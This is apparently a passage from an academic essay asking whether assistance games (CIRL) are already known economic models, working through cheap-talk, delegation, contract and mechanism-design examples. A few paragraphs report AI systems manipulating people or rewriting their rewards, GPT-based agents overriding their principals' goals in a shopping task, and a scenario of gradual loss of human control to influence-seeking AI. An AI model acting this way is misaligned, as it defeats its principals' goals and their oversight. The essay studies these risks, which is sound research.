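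With any positive bias $b$, she cannot simply report $\theta$. If the machine believed her, she would do better to report $\theta + b$, and the machine would then have no reason to believe her. She can still make a vaguer statement credible by naming only the interval in which $\theta$ lies. The machine replies with the midpoint of that interval. At the cutoff $\theta_i$ between two neighbouring intervals she must be indifferent between the two replies, so her favourite action has to lie halfway between their midpoints:

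$$\theta_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{i-1}+\theta_i}{2} + \frac{\theta_i+\theta_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

This rearranges to

$$\theta_{i+1} - \theta_i = (\theta_i - \theta_{i-1}) + 4b,$$

so each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. If the lowest has length $\ell$, then $N$ intervals have a total length of $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $\ell$ has to be positive, $N$ different messages are possible only if

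$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

For a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so she can send at most three. The intervals are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 long, so her statements become vaguer as $\theta$ rises. The machine's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she said nothing. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two messages are impossible, so she cannot tell the machine anything.

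In an assistance game, $b$ is zero. The condition then holds for every $N$, so she can report $\theta$ exactly and the loss falls to zero. The players may still end up ignoring each other, as in the two-button case, but not because their interests differ. Crawford and Sobel's main result, which relates the amount of information communicated to the size of the bias, becomes trivial.

If the human has only $N$ signals, the pair does best by dividing the range into $N$ equal intervals, which gives an average loss of $1/(12N^2)$. A second signal reduces the loss from 0.083 to 0.021, but going from two to four reduces it only to 0.005. If each doubling of the signals adds 0.03 to the pair's loss, they should stop at two, even though they trust each other completely. CIRL has this kind of added loss built in because the human's actions have to serve both as work and as messages, whereas Crawford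 and Sobel's messages only inform and add no loss.

Economists have also studied costly signals. In Spence's (1973) model, the agent signals to the principal: able workers get an education that less able ones would find too hard to be worth copying, which lets employers tell them apart. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an AI version in which the agent again does the signalling. A system's willingness to ask for human input might indicate how well aligned it is, since a badly aligned system loses more when a human overrules it. They point out that counting requests would not be enough, because a system could ask only where it already agreed with the human. In CIRL, the human signals to help the machine rather than to prove her own quality.

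### Informed principals and delegated decisions

Myerson (1983) and later Maskin and Tirole (1990, 1992) moved the private information to the principal. In their models of an informed principal, the contract she offers can reveal some of her information to the agent. For example, an employer who offers shares instead of a salary may lead applicants to wonder what she knows about how much cash the company will have next year. Myerson showed that she can avoid revealing information through her offer by offering the same arrangement whatever she knows and using her information only after the agent has accepted.

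An informed principal holds the private information, as the human does in CIRL. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) even calls the human's utility her "type", the game-theory term for a player's private information. But an informed principal considers how much to reveal, because the agent might use the information against her. If they had a common payoff, she would reveal everything at once. In the off-switch game, the human can't do this because she is assumed to be unable to write down her utility function correctly, a difficulty that informed principals don't have.

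Other economists asked who should make the decision. Holmström (1984) studied a principal who lets a better-informed agent choose from a restricted set of actions. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegating a decision with asking for advice and then deciding. In the example with the bias of 0.05, the machine loses about 0.016 on average if it listens to the human and then decides. If it lets her choose, she picks $\theta + b$ and it loses $b^2$, or 0.0025, about a sixth as much. With a bias of 0.3, it would lose 0.09 by delegating and 0.083 by guessing, so it should keep the decision. With no bias, the machine loses nothing by delegating to an informed person, and a critic will see its deference in the off-switch game as this simplest case.

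Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, an agent who expects an informed principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate. The principal may therefore gain by staying uninformed, since she can then credibly promise not to interfere. They think this could matter for powerful AI systems, whose behaviour may depend on what they believe their overseers know. It matters less in an assistance game, where a well-informed human overrules the machine only when doing so raises their shared payoff. The prospect of being overruled therefore does not discourage the machine from learning something useful.

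### Contracts with gaps

Each of these models begins with someone who knows what she wants. The theory of incomplete contracts helps explain why it might be so hard for her to tell an agent. A complete contract would state what the agent gets for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long regarded such contracts as impossible in practice, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers misspecify rewards for similar reasons. People do not foresee every contingency when drafting a lease or programming a robot. Working out more terms takes time and money. Courts cannot verify some facts, and engineers cannot yet train a system to recognise some features of a situation. The parties may also choose to leave a gap until they know more.

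They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function does not include vases. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase. She knows that courts, employers and neighbours would blame her for breaking it, so her contract has unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that aligned machines will need some way to consult these outside norms. They do not recommend programming in a list of norms, because that would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

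In this translation, the stated reward is the contract and $\theta$ is what the parties meant by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same connection in the off-switch paper, calling the impossibility of specifying the right reward in advance directly analogous to contractual incompleteness. Designers can also use results from this economics. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that if only some of an agent's tasks are measurable, strong rewards for those can draw effort away from the rest. It may therefore be better to pay a teacher a flat salary than to pay her for test scores. By the same reasoning, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding a self-driving car less for speed if its designers can't reliably reward considerate driving.

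The analogy is weaker for assistance games than for reward design in general. When a contract turns out badly, the principal usually has to pay the agent to accept a new one, and the terms of the old contract affect the price. A powerful AI with a fixed reward might need a similar "buyout". A machine in an assistance game doesn't need one, because new evidence about $\theta$ changes its estimate while its goal stays the same. Hadfield-Menell also finds the fit imperfect in his thesis. He compares planned renegotiation to one of his protocols, which limits a machine to familiar settings and updates its incentives when it meets a new one. But in that model a complete specification exists and would work everywhere. He considers another of his models closer to the economists' case. In it, the human is still learning which of several options is best, so any instructions she fixed at the start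 would be premature.

None of this yields a theorem about assistance games, which limits its use to the critic. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* contains no such theorem, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes that paper as mostly a conceptual framework before setting up its own principal-agent optimisation problem.

### The models compared

The table shows what each part of an assistance game becomes in the economists' models.

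| Model | Human | Machine | Reward parameter $\theta$ | How the human conveys it | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Human | Machine | Known only to the human | Actions that also affect the world | Identical |
| Standard principal-agent model | Principal | Agent | No counterpart; the agent's effort or ability is hidden | Nothing to convey; she sets the pay | Different |
| Team theory | One member | Another member | Part of the state that only one member sees | In the basic model, she doesn't | Identical |
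| Sender-receiver game | Sender | Receiver | The state that the sender sees | Free messages | Differ by a bias |
| Informed principal | Principal | Agent | The principal's type | The contract offer, or reports after it | Different |
| Delegation | Informed party, usually the agent | Party with the right to decide, usually the principal | What the informed party knows | Advice, or the decision itself | Differ by a bias |
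| Incomplete contracts | Principal | Agent | What the contract leaves unsaid | Contract, renegotiation, outside norms | Different |

Team theory is the only one of these models with identical payoffs, and when extended to members who observe one another, it covers all of CIRL. The critic is therefore right that an assistance game is a special case of a model economists already had. Sender-receiver games are the next closest, provided the bias is zero and sending a message lowers the payoff.

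The critic has more trouble showing that economists had already proved the results. Planning algorithms and hardness proofs for POMDPs apply directly to the machine's problem, but most of the famous economic results are about how much damage conflicting interests do. They cover how large the agent's rent is, how many messages get through, and how much bias a principal should tolerate before she takes a decision back. When the human and the machine share a payoff, the rent is zero, every message gets through, and there is no bias to make the principal take the decision back. These answers are correct, but they don't show how a human should act so that a machine will understand her. Only team theory addresses that question, and its general answer is to maximise over both decision rules together, which is also where the joint reduction started.

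### Whether an artificial agent has interests of its own

People who work on assistance games usually reply to the principal-agent comparison that the employees in economic models are people with their own desires, whereas designers choose what a machine pursues. In the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the difference in information, because designers who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. The off-switch paper likewise denies any "inherent" misalignment between human and robot. LaCroix accepts this difference but still treats alignment as a principal-agent problem. He argues that in economics conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for such a problem, since the right contract can overcome them when both sides have the same information. He thinks that with AI, a badly specified objective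 can cause the problem by itself.

This reply works against the textbook model, but it supports much of the team theorist's case. If the machine has no interests of its own, the two players are a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. Hadfield-Menell's citations are slight evidence for this. His thesis has a section on the economics of principals and agents and draws at some length on the work on incomplete contracts, but its bibliography lists neither Marschak and Radner nor Crawford and Sobel, whose models are closer to his.

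Real machines may also not fit the assumption. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that once designers have given a system a particular reward and begun to train it, any gap between that reward and what people value creates a conflict of interest. They call a system "weakly strategic" if it merely does well by its stated reward at people's expense, and "strongly strategic" if it might rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. Phelps and Ranson (2023) argue that training cannot remove the conflict. In their abstract, reproduced in a comment under the blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, they report that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Those language models are old, and one simple task cannot show what training can achieve. But if Phelps and Ranson are right about deployed systems, the older economic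 models, in which interests conflict, describe those systems better than an assistance game does.

The economist Robin Hanson wrote that post in response to a much larger claim by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had described a future in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals and seek influence. Hanson replied that this would require enormous agency rents, and that the large literature on agency gives no reason to expect them. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and therefore as clever as an agent can be, yet their models still tend to show modest rents. He asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for people to manage the kingdom, and argues that it is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with more capable agents to choose from.

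Carlier and Davidson disagreed with Hanson's reading of Christiano. They argued that ordinary-sized rents would be enough, because AI systems could accumulate them and use the influence later. They also doubted that agency theory could settle the matter. After a long search and conversations with contract theorists, they had found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They found that small changes in the models' assumptions alter the results. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas many people who worry about AI expect it to do something nobody foresaw. Hanson answered that such unawareness is also common in ordinary agency relations, so economists would have had good reason to model it if omitting it were making their theories fail. Carlier and Davidson replied that, according to economists they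 had consulted, the conclusions of models of unawareness follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson said the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

Their dispute doesn't settle whether assistance games are known economic models, because a machine whose only goal is what the human wants collects no rent, however clever it is. But Carlier and Davidson's point about unforeseen actions, a limitation they saw in the economists' models, also applies to CIRL. Both players in a CIRL game know every available action and the set of possible reward parameters. If what the human wants is missing from that set, the machine gives it a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

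### Several humans and one machine

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to get people to reveal what they know when they might gain by lying. It adds little when one human and a machine share a payoff, because the human has no reason to lie. It becomes relevant when two people share a machine, because either might then gain by lying.

A household machine can set the thermostat anywhere between 10 and 30 degrees. One resident wants 18 and the other wants 26. If the machine averages their requests and both are honest, it chooses 22. But the first resident can lower the temperature by asking for less than 18, and the second can raise it by asking for more than 26. They keep exaggerating until the first asks for 10 and the second for 30, and the machine chooses 20. Its only objective may still be their combined comfort, but it no longer learns anything from their requests.

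A better rule can remove the incentive to lie in some cases. If a third resident wants 21 degrees and the machine uses the middle request instead of the average, it chooses 21. The resident who wants 26 gains nothing by asking for 30, because 21 stays in the middle. She can change the outcome only by asking for less than 21, which would make her colder. Mechanism designers look for rules of this kind, and voting theorists have proved that such rules often don't exist.

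People who work on assistance games saw this early. The CIRL paper proposes an extension "akin to mechanism design", in which the robot serves a group of people who may have competing objectives. Hadfield-Menell adds that the second human may be the system's designer rather than another user. The designer and the user may want different things, and each may then conceal preferences that the other could exploit. He reports an initial analysis of assistance games with several principals, in which Fickinger and colleagues (2020) show that several of voting theory's negative results can be avoided if the people are directly rewarded for a large enough share of what they do themselves. People then have less reason to mislead the machine, because doing so wastes their own effort.

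The economist's case is strongest for assistance games with many humans. These humans have private information and conflicting interests, which is the situation mechanism designers study, and the theorems that became trivial with one human apply again. This gives much less support to the claim that CIRL, which has only one human, is a known economic model.

### Economists on AI agents since 2025

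Economists have recently begun to write about AI agents, and few of them treat the subject as settled. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that a POMDP is a special case of the dynamic decision problems economists analyse, which would make the POMDP critic's case part of the economist's. But they reject the idea that "simple relabeling" within existing models would be enough. They argue, about AI agents in general, that evidence of how the agents behave is thin and that the systems change quickly. They add that small differences between people and machines can have large effects once many of them interact, and that designers cannot be sure what a trained system is optimising. They are cautious about the assumption that matters most for assistance games. They note that most people dislike work, whereas designers can ostensibly give an AI agent a reward function that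 keeps it from shirking, though such an agent may be harder to control in other ways.

Other authors want to apply the old framework more or less directly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) holds that the coordination problems of AI agents are structurally equivalent to the losses economists attribute to agency. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) describe the training of a language model as a contract that pairs an action with a reward. In their account, the model can accept or reject the contract, and it rejects the contract when its output fails to converge on what the user wanted. This matches the participation constraint in name only, because a model that fails to learn has not declined the contract for a better alternative.

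When economists discuss assistance games at all, they tend to place them beside their own models without merging the two. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), on taxation when AI agents act for people, reviews delegation theory and the CIRL paper under one heading, but describes delegation theory as the study of authority under conflicting objectives and lists CIRL separately with research on uncertain preferences. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds it unrealistic that principals in the models of Aghion and Tirole and of Dessein know how biased their agents are. It asks when people should delegate to an AI system if they are unsure of both its alignment and its ability, and presents this question as coming before the cooperative one in the 2016 CIRL paper.

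The newest models also assume that the human is uncertain about the machine. According to *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), Fudenberg and Liang study delegation to an AI whose alignment is unknown, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris consider an AI agent that may have private information about its own alignment, beliefs and feasible actions. In such models, the machine has private information and the human has to design rules that protect her from the machine. CIRL instead assumes that the machine shares the human's objective and that the only private information is what she wants.

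## The case that assistance games are a substantive extension

The researchers who developed assistance games accept that they reduce to POMDPs, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved one of the reductions. They still regard CIRL as a new model because it describes a machine whose only objective is whatever the human wants, and a human player who can choose to teach it. Teaching and learning don't have to be written into the model, because both raise the payoff that the two players share.

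### Machines that do not know their objective

The argument for putting the objective in the human comes mainly from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL paper. In lecture slides, Russell (2019) says that AI researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, and that he would rather have machines whose actions are likely to achieve ours. Under the usual definition, someone has to give the machine an objective to optimise, and he notes that control theory, economics, operations research and statistics work the same way. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of AI. He expects it to become less and less tenable in real applications because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly.

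He proposes three principles in its place. The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. A CIRL game formalises these principles by having the robot share the human's reward, hiding the reward's parameter $\theta$ from the robot, and letting the robot observe the human's actions.

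In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell adds that the standard model is a special case of the new one. If someone wrote down the whole objective correctly, $P_0$ would put all its probability on a single $\theta$, and the machine would have an ordinary planning problem. This reverses the critic's special-case argument, but it helps the defenders little, since an MDP is also a special case of a POMDP.

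Russell argues against machines that treat their stated objective as certain. The assistants in Fern and colleagues' earlier work did not do this. The CIRL paper also gives its robot a "fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", so in one sense the objective is still fixed, and only its content is unknown. Russell's argument is a good reason to abandon the standard model, but others had done so before 2016. If CIRL is new, its novelty has to come from the human's role in the game.

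### How CIRL differs from its neighbours

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to align a machine with a person, where the machine watches her, infers her reward function and optimises it. One is that a robot that sees she wants coffee in the morning, and adopts her reward function as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell described the result to Filan as a robot that washes its own face and then tries to drink coffee. He didn't consider this flaw a serious worry, because designers can correct it by having the robot pursue her reward on her behalf.

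The other flaw is that IRL assumes the person is simply doing her task. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. She would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies, and tell it what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or practise making a few cups under her guidance. None of this fits the usual IRL set-up. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a person in an IRL problem can't describe her goals in words and can only show the system how she would like it to talk.

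The paper departs from Fern and colleagues, who treat the user as part of the environment. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell explains why this matters using the example of a coffee machine with a new owner. She can order today's drink or spend five minutes at an interface describing what kinds of coffee she likes. Describing her taste benefits her only through future drinks, and only if the machine hasn't already learned what she likes. Her behaviour therefore depends on the machine's beliefs, whereas observations in a POMDP depend only on the state of the world.

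Optimal teaching research already modeled a teacher who reasons about the learner and looks for the examples that train it best. Cakmak and Lopes (2012) applied this idea to reward functions. Their teacher picks starting positions, an expert acts from each one, and the learner uses IRL to infer the reward. The teacher tries to pick the positions that will leave the learner as certain as possible. Optimal teaching therefore aims for efficient learning, while the human in CIRL aims only for reward and teaches when doing so increases it. The paperclip-and-staple example from the CIRL paper shows how much this difference can change what she should do.

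### Paperclips and staples

A batch $(p, q)$ of $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is worth $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$ to the human. She makes $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$ or $(2,0)$. The machine, which starts with a uniform belief about $\theta$, then makes $(0,90)$, $(50,50)$ or $(90,0)$.

Suppose first that she ignores the machine and makes two of whichever item she prefers. If $\theta$ is 1/2, all three options are worth 1 to her, and in the paper she makes one of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behavior "demonstration by expert" because she maximizes the reward from her own action.

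If the machine knows her rule and sees two staples, its mean estimate of $\theta$ is 1/4. It expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5 and the mixed batch to be worth 50, so it makes staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that $\theta$ is exactly 1/2. The mixed batch is then worth 50 and 90 of either item are worth 45, so it makes the mixed batch.

Now let her take these replies into account. Each of her options brings a different total:

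| She makes | The machine makes | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,2)$ | $(0,90)$ | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $(50,50)$ | $51$ |
| $(2,0)$ | $(90,0)$ | $92\theta$ |

She is indifferent between two staples and one of each when

$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

By the same reasoning, she switches to two paperclips at $51/92$, or about 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each, although as an expert she would do so only at 1/2.

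When $\theta = 0.49$, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she loses 0.02 by making one of each. In return, the machine makes the mixed batch, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. Her total rises from 46.92 to 51, a gain of about 4.1.

The machine has no reason to change its replies once she does this. One of each now means that $\theta$ lies between $41/92$ and $51/92$, with an average still of 1/2, and two staples still clearly indicate that she prefers staples. Each player's rule is therefore a best reply to the other's.

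The average gain is tiny, however. By our own arithmetic, which is not in the paper, the expert rule and the machine's reply to it are worth

$$2\int_0^{1/2} 92(1-\theta)\, d\theta = 69,$$

and teaching adds

$$2\int_{41/92}^{1/2} \big(51 - 92(1-\theta)\big)\, d\theta = \frac{25}{92} \approx 0.27,$$

for a total of about 69.27. Only 11% of possible goals fall in the range where she changes her action. There was also little to win, since a machine that knew $\theta$ from the start would raise the total only to about 69.28.

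The same arithmetic shows how an assistance game differs from optimal teaching. A teacher who cared only about reducing the machine's uncertainty would divide the range of $\theta$ into equal thirds, one for each of her three actions. The machine would then be less uncertain on average than under either of the other rules, but the pair's expected value would fall to about 68.11, worse than if she had ignored the machine. With $\theta = 0.4$, for example, she would make one of each and earn 51, whereas making two staples would have earned her 55.2. A human who maximises reward avoids this mistake because she considers how each lesson affects the total.

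### What Theorem 3 proves

The example proves the CIRL paper's third theorem. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's rule and $\mathrm{br}(\pi)$ for the best reply to a rule $\pi$. The theorem applies to apprenticeship games, in which the human demonstrates first and the machine later works alone. It states that in some of these games

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

Many methods for teaching robots by demonstration assume that the person is an expert demonstrator. The theorem shows that a machine that does the best it can on that assumption can give the person a reason to violate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the machine learn fast. They also warn that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs, citing a study of the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

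One example is enough to prove that such games exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, how much teaching helps in them, or whether real people would notice the opportunity to teach.

A critic can add that finding the human's best reply takes no new theory. Once the machine's rule is fixed, the human faces a single-agent problem, which the paper itself describes as a POMDP whose state includes the machine's belief. This is the fixed-human reduction with the players swapped. The critic is right about each step taken alone, but the theorem compares the rule that the machine's designer assumed the human would follow with the human's best reply to the resulting machine, and neither single-agent problem contains that comparison. Checking whether two players' rules are best replies to each other is ordinary game theory, which the defenders claim robot learning needed.

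### Simulated teachers

The office-supply game is small enough to solve by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching helps in a larger problem, in which a robot moves on a grid. The human steers the robot for the first half of the game, starting from the middle of the grid. The robot then starts from a random cell and steers itself. A cell's reward depends on how close it is to each of several known points, and $\theta$ gives each point a weight between $-1$ and 1.

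The expert demonstration heads for the highest reward and stays there, so in the paper's illustration the robot learns where that spot is and little else. An instructive demonstration follows the route $\tau$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the route, in this case closeness to each point, so the first term is the reward collected on the way. The vector $\phi_\theta$ contains the feature totals the robot would expect, on average, from a human with weights $\theta$. The second term therefore penalises routes that would mislead the robot about $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the illustration, the instructive route visits both areas of high reward.

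The researchers drew 500 random values of $\theta$ for maps with three features and for maps with ten, and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. The robot always learned by maximum-entropy IRL, a method that expects a good but somewhat noisy demonstrator. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis, where lower is better throughout:

| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
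|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret (reward lost by planning with the inferred weights) | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between the routes implied by the true and inferred weights | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between true and inferred rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. With ten features, the robot's estimate of the rewards was only slightly more accurate, but its regret fell by almost three-quarters, so it had learned what it needed to act well without learning the whole reward function.

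No people took part. An algorithm computed both demonstrations, and the simulated teacher was given the exact $\theta$ and the robot's learning method. The results therefore show how much a skilled teacher could help such a robot, but not whether human users would teach this way. The task also favours teaching, because a robot that may start anywhere needs to learn about more of the map than just the best spot.

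A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expects its teacher to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect rationality, many values of $\theta$ predict the same route, and the teacher can't show which value is hers. Regret was lowest between these extremes, so the designer's choice of human model limits what even an ideal teacher can convey.

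The robot on the grid does not know that anyone is teaching it, but in the cooking task, where a human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, both players adapt. Under the IRL approach, she picks at random among the ingredients her recipe needs, and the robot may still be unsure what she wants after her first move. In the CIRL solution, she reaches for tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a move if she were cooking alone, but the robot knows that she would have taken tomatoes for soup, so it infers that she wants a sandwich. In computed solutions with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the CIRL pair always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

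This is better evidence for the defenders than the staples example, because the gain is large and depends on both rules. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nobody told the human to signal or rewarded the robot for gathering information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a key property of CIRL. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) likewise names an incentive to ask questions as the first property of a robot that plays the game optimally.

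The shared reward also determines what the machine learns about its user. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a system that can only design computer chips. It will learn what its user wants from a chip and ignore her other preferences, because knowing them wouldn't help it do anything useful for her. Its designer doesn't have to add a rule to limit what it learns.

### A tool for analysis

Hadfield-Menell later made the game one part of a longer argument. His thesis has three components and begins with the claim that incomplete or incorrect incentives create an alignment problem between a system and the people it serves. Suppose a coffee machine learns to correct the mistakes its owner makes when she orders half asleep. She sometimes chooses a low-calorie drink to keep within a weekly budget, but the machine's model of her preferences doesn't include the budget. The machine treats those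 orders as mistakes and starts making only the high-calorie drinks she usually prefers.

The second component is that designers can address the problem with systems that respond to uncertainty about the intended goal. The third is that assistance games can model the problem. He describes these games as "computationally similar" to POMDPs, but says that they also capture the human's ability to act strategically, lead to different solutions from IRL, and show the need for solutions that still work when the human changes strategy. He argues for the first two components with models in which the human's behaviour is fixed, so a critic can accept both without accepting that the human has to be a player, and the case for a substantive extension depends on the third.

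In his interview with Filan the same year, he called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said engineers could build near-term systems from them and would benefit from doing so. But he did not claim that building today's systems this way would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because he thought the available Bayesian inference methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for systems powerful enough to pose that risk.

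In his account, the model lets researchers suppose that the person follows one strategy and the machine another, and work out how well they would do together. The best possible pair of strategies is useful mainly as a limit on how well any pair can do. If even that pair leaves the machine without information about something the person cares about, better teaching within the same game can't solve the problem, and designers need more interaction or more information before they deploy the system. Solving the coordinator's POMDP gives this limit, so on this view the joint reduction is part of how the model is used.

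### Signalling between partners

The main objection to this argument is that earlier work had already studied partners who accept a loss to inform each other. Hans Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) describes two controllers who share one objective. The first knows the state of a system exactly but is penalized for changing it. The second can act without penalty but sees the state only through noise. Witsenhausen proved that the best linear rules can do worse than a scheme in which the first controller pushes the state to one of two values that the second can easily tell apart. The human who makes one paperclip and one staple at $\theta = 0.49$ does much the same thing, accepting a small loss so that her partner can interpret her action.

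The related work cited in the CIRL paper supports the objection. In 2013 Dragan, a coauthor, had published with Srinivasa a method for finding the robot motions that best convey what the robot intends. Golland and colleagues (2010) had a similar method for choosing descriptions of where things are. Both methods use a model of the observer's inference to choose actions or words, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their own method for instructive demonstrations analogous. Linguists have long studied the listener's half of the problem. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. The machine reasons in the same way when it sees its human wait and infers that the human wants a sandwich.

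Partners with a common interest were already known to sacrifice some reward to be understood, so the defenders' better reply is that they applied this idea to a different kind of problem. The first controller in Witsenhausen's problem is a device that an engineer can program with whatever rule works best. In CIRL the sender is a person conveying what she wants, so the machine's designer has to predict her behaviour and can't program it. IRL researchers had been predicting it by assuming that people give expert demonstrations. Theorem 3 shows that when a robot relies on this assumption, the person can have a reason to act differently. This is a specific criticism of how IRL researchers were building robots, and it did not appear in the earlier work on signalling.

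## Whether it matters that the human is a player

The human with two buttons and a drinks machine can get what she wants if she and the machine change their rules together, but they could settle on either of two codes. She can press left for tea and right for coffee, or the other way round. Suppose she is equally likely to want either drink, pressing takes no effort, and the drink she wants is worth 1 to both players and the other drink nothing. They always get 1 if they use the same code, but 0 if they use opposite codes, because she then gets the wrong drink every time.

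Either code gives the machine a well-defined POMDP. With one code, a left press means that she wants tea, so the best response is to make tea. With the other, the best response to the same press is to make coffee. But neither POMDP determines which code she will use, because her code is one of the inputs. The joint reduction doesn't determine it either, because the coordinator has two optimal policies, one for each code, and a planning program may return either.

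Fisac, Gates and colleagues give nearly the same example in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), in which a person presses a blue or red button to ask a robot for a blue or red object. Pressing the blue button for the blue object seems more natural, but the reverse works equally well if both sides expect it. They add that people tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. An engineer can use this fact about people, but she has to add it to the model herself.

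### Treating the code as another unknown

The critic has a quick reply. If the machine doesn't know the human's code, the code can go into the hidden state along with her goal. Let $q$ be the machine's probability that she presses left for tea. After a left press, it gives tea a probability of $q$ and coffee $1-q$, so its best expected payoff is

$$\max(q,\, 1-q).$$

The machine gets the drink right 90% of the time when $q = 0.9$, but when $q = 0.5$ the button press carries no information. If the game goes on, the machine can also learn the code. Suppose it answers a left press with tea, and she pours the tea away and makes herself a coffee. The machine now knows both what she wants and what her left press meant. All of this is ordinary POMDP planning, and it works for any fixed rule she might be following, provided the machine gave that rule some probability at the start.

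A defender will ask where $q$ comes from. If a mechanism pressed the buttons, an engineer could estimate $q$ by watching it and counting. But the human picks her code to suit the machine. She presses left for tea if she thinks the machine will probably read it that way, so $q$ should be the machine's probability that she thinks so. Her belief should in turn depend on whether she expects $q$ to be above one half. The two estimates are consistent if both favour left-for-tea, and equally consistent if both favour left-for-coffee. Adding a variable for the code therefore lets the model represent the missing information but does not supply it.

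In an assistance game, the right prior over the human's behaviour can depend on the policy that the machine computes from that prior. The critic can fairly answer that every Bayesian model has to get its prior from somewhere, and that needing one does not make weather forecasting a new theory. But a weather forecaster does not face this dependence, because the weather does not change in response to the forecast.

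### Beliefs about beliefs

Fisac and colleagues describe a regress in which the robot needs a belief about the human's objective, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on. They note that the joint reduction avoids this regress only if both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the game starts.

The interactive POMDP, which Fern and colleagues mentioned but found too complex for their assistants, deals with the regress more directly. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005, player $i$ faces a state that includes a model of player $j$:

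$$IS_i = S \times M_j.$$

Here $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_j$ is the set of models of the other player. Some of these models are simple, such as one in which $j$ picks every action with equal probability. Others give $j$ beliefs, preferences and the ability to choose rationally, and $j$'s beliefs may include beliefs about $i$.

To make this computable, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the beliefs in levels. A level-0 player treats everyone else as noise in the environment, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 player has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other player, a level-2 player has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. If a player considers at most $M$ models at each level, solving the problem at level $l$ means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about a thousand POMDPs at level 3. Much of POMDP theory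 still holds with finitely many levels, including the result that a belief summarises the whole history. With infinitely many levels, even the belief update is computable only in the limit.

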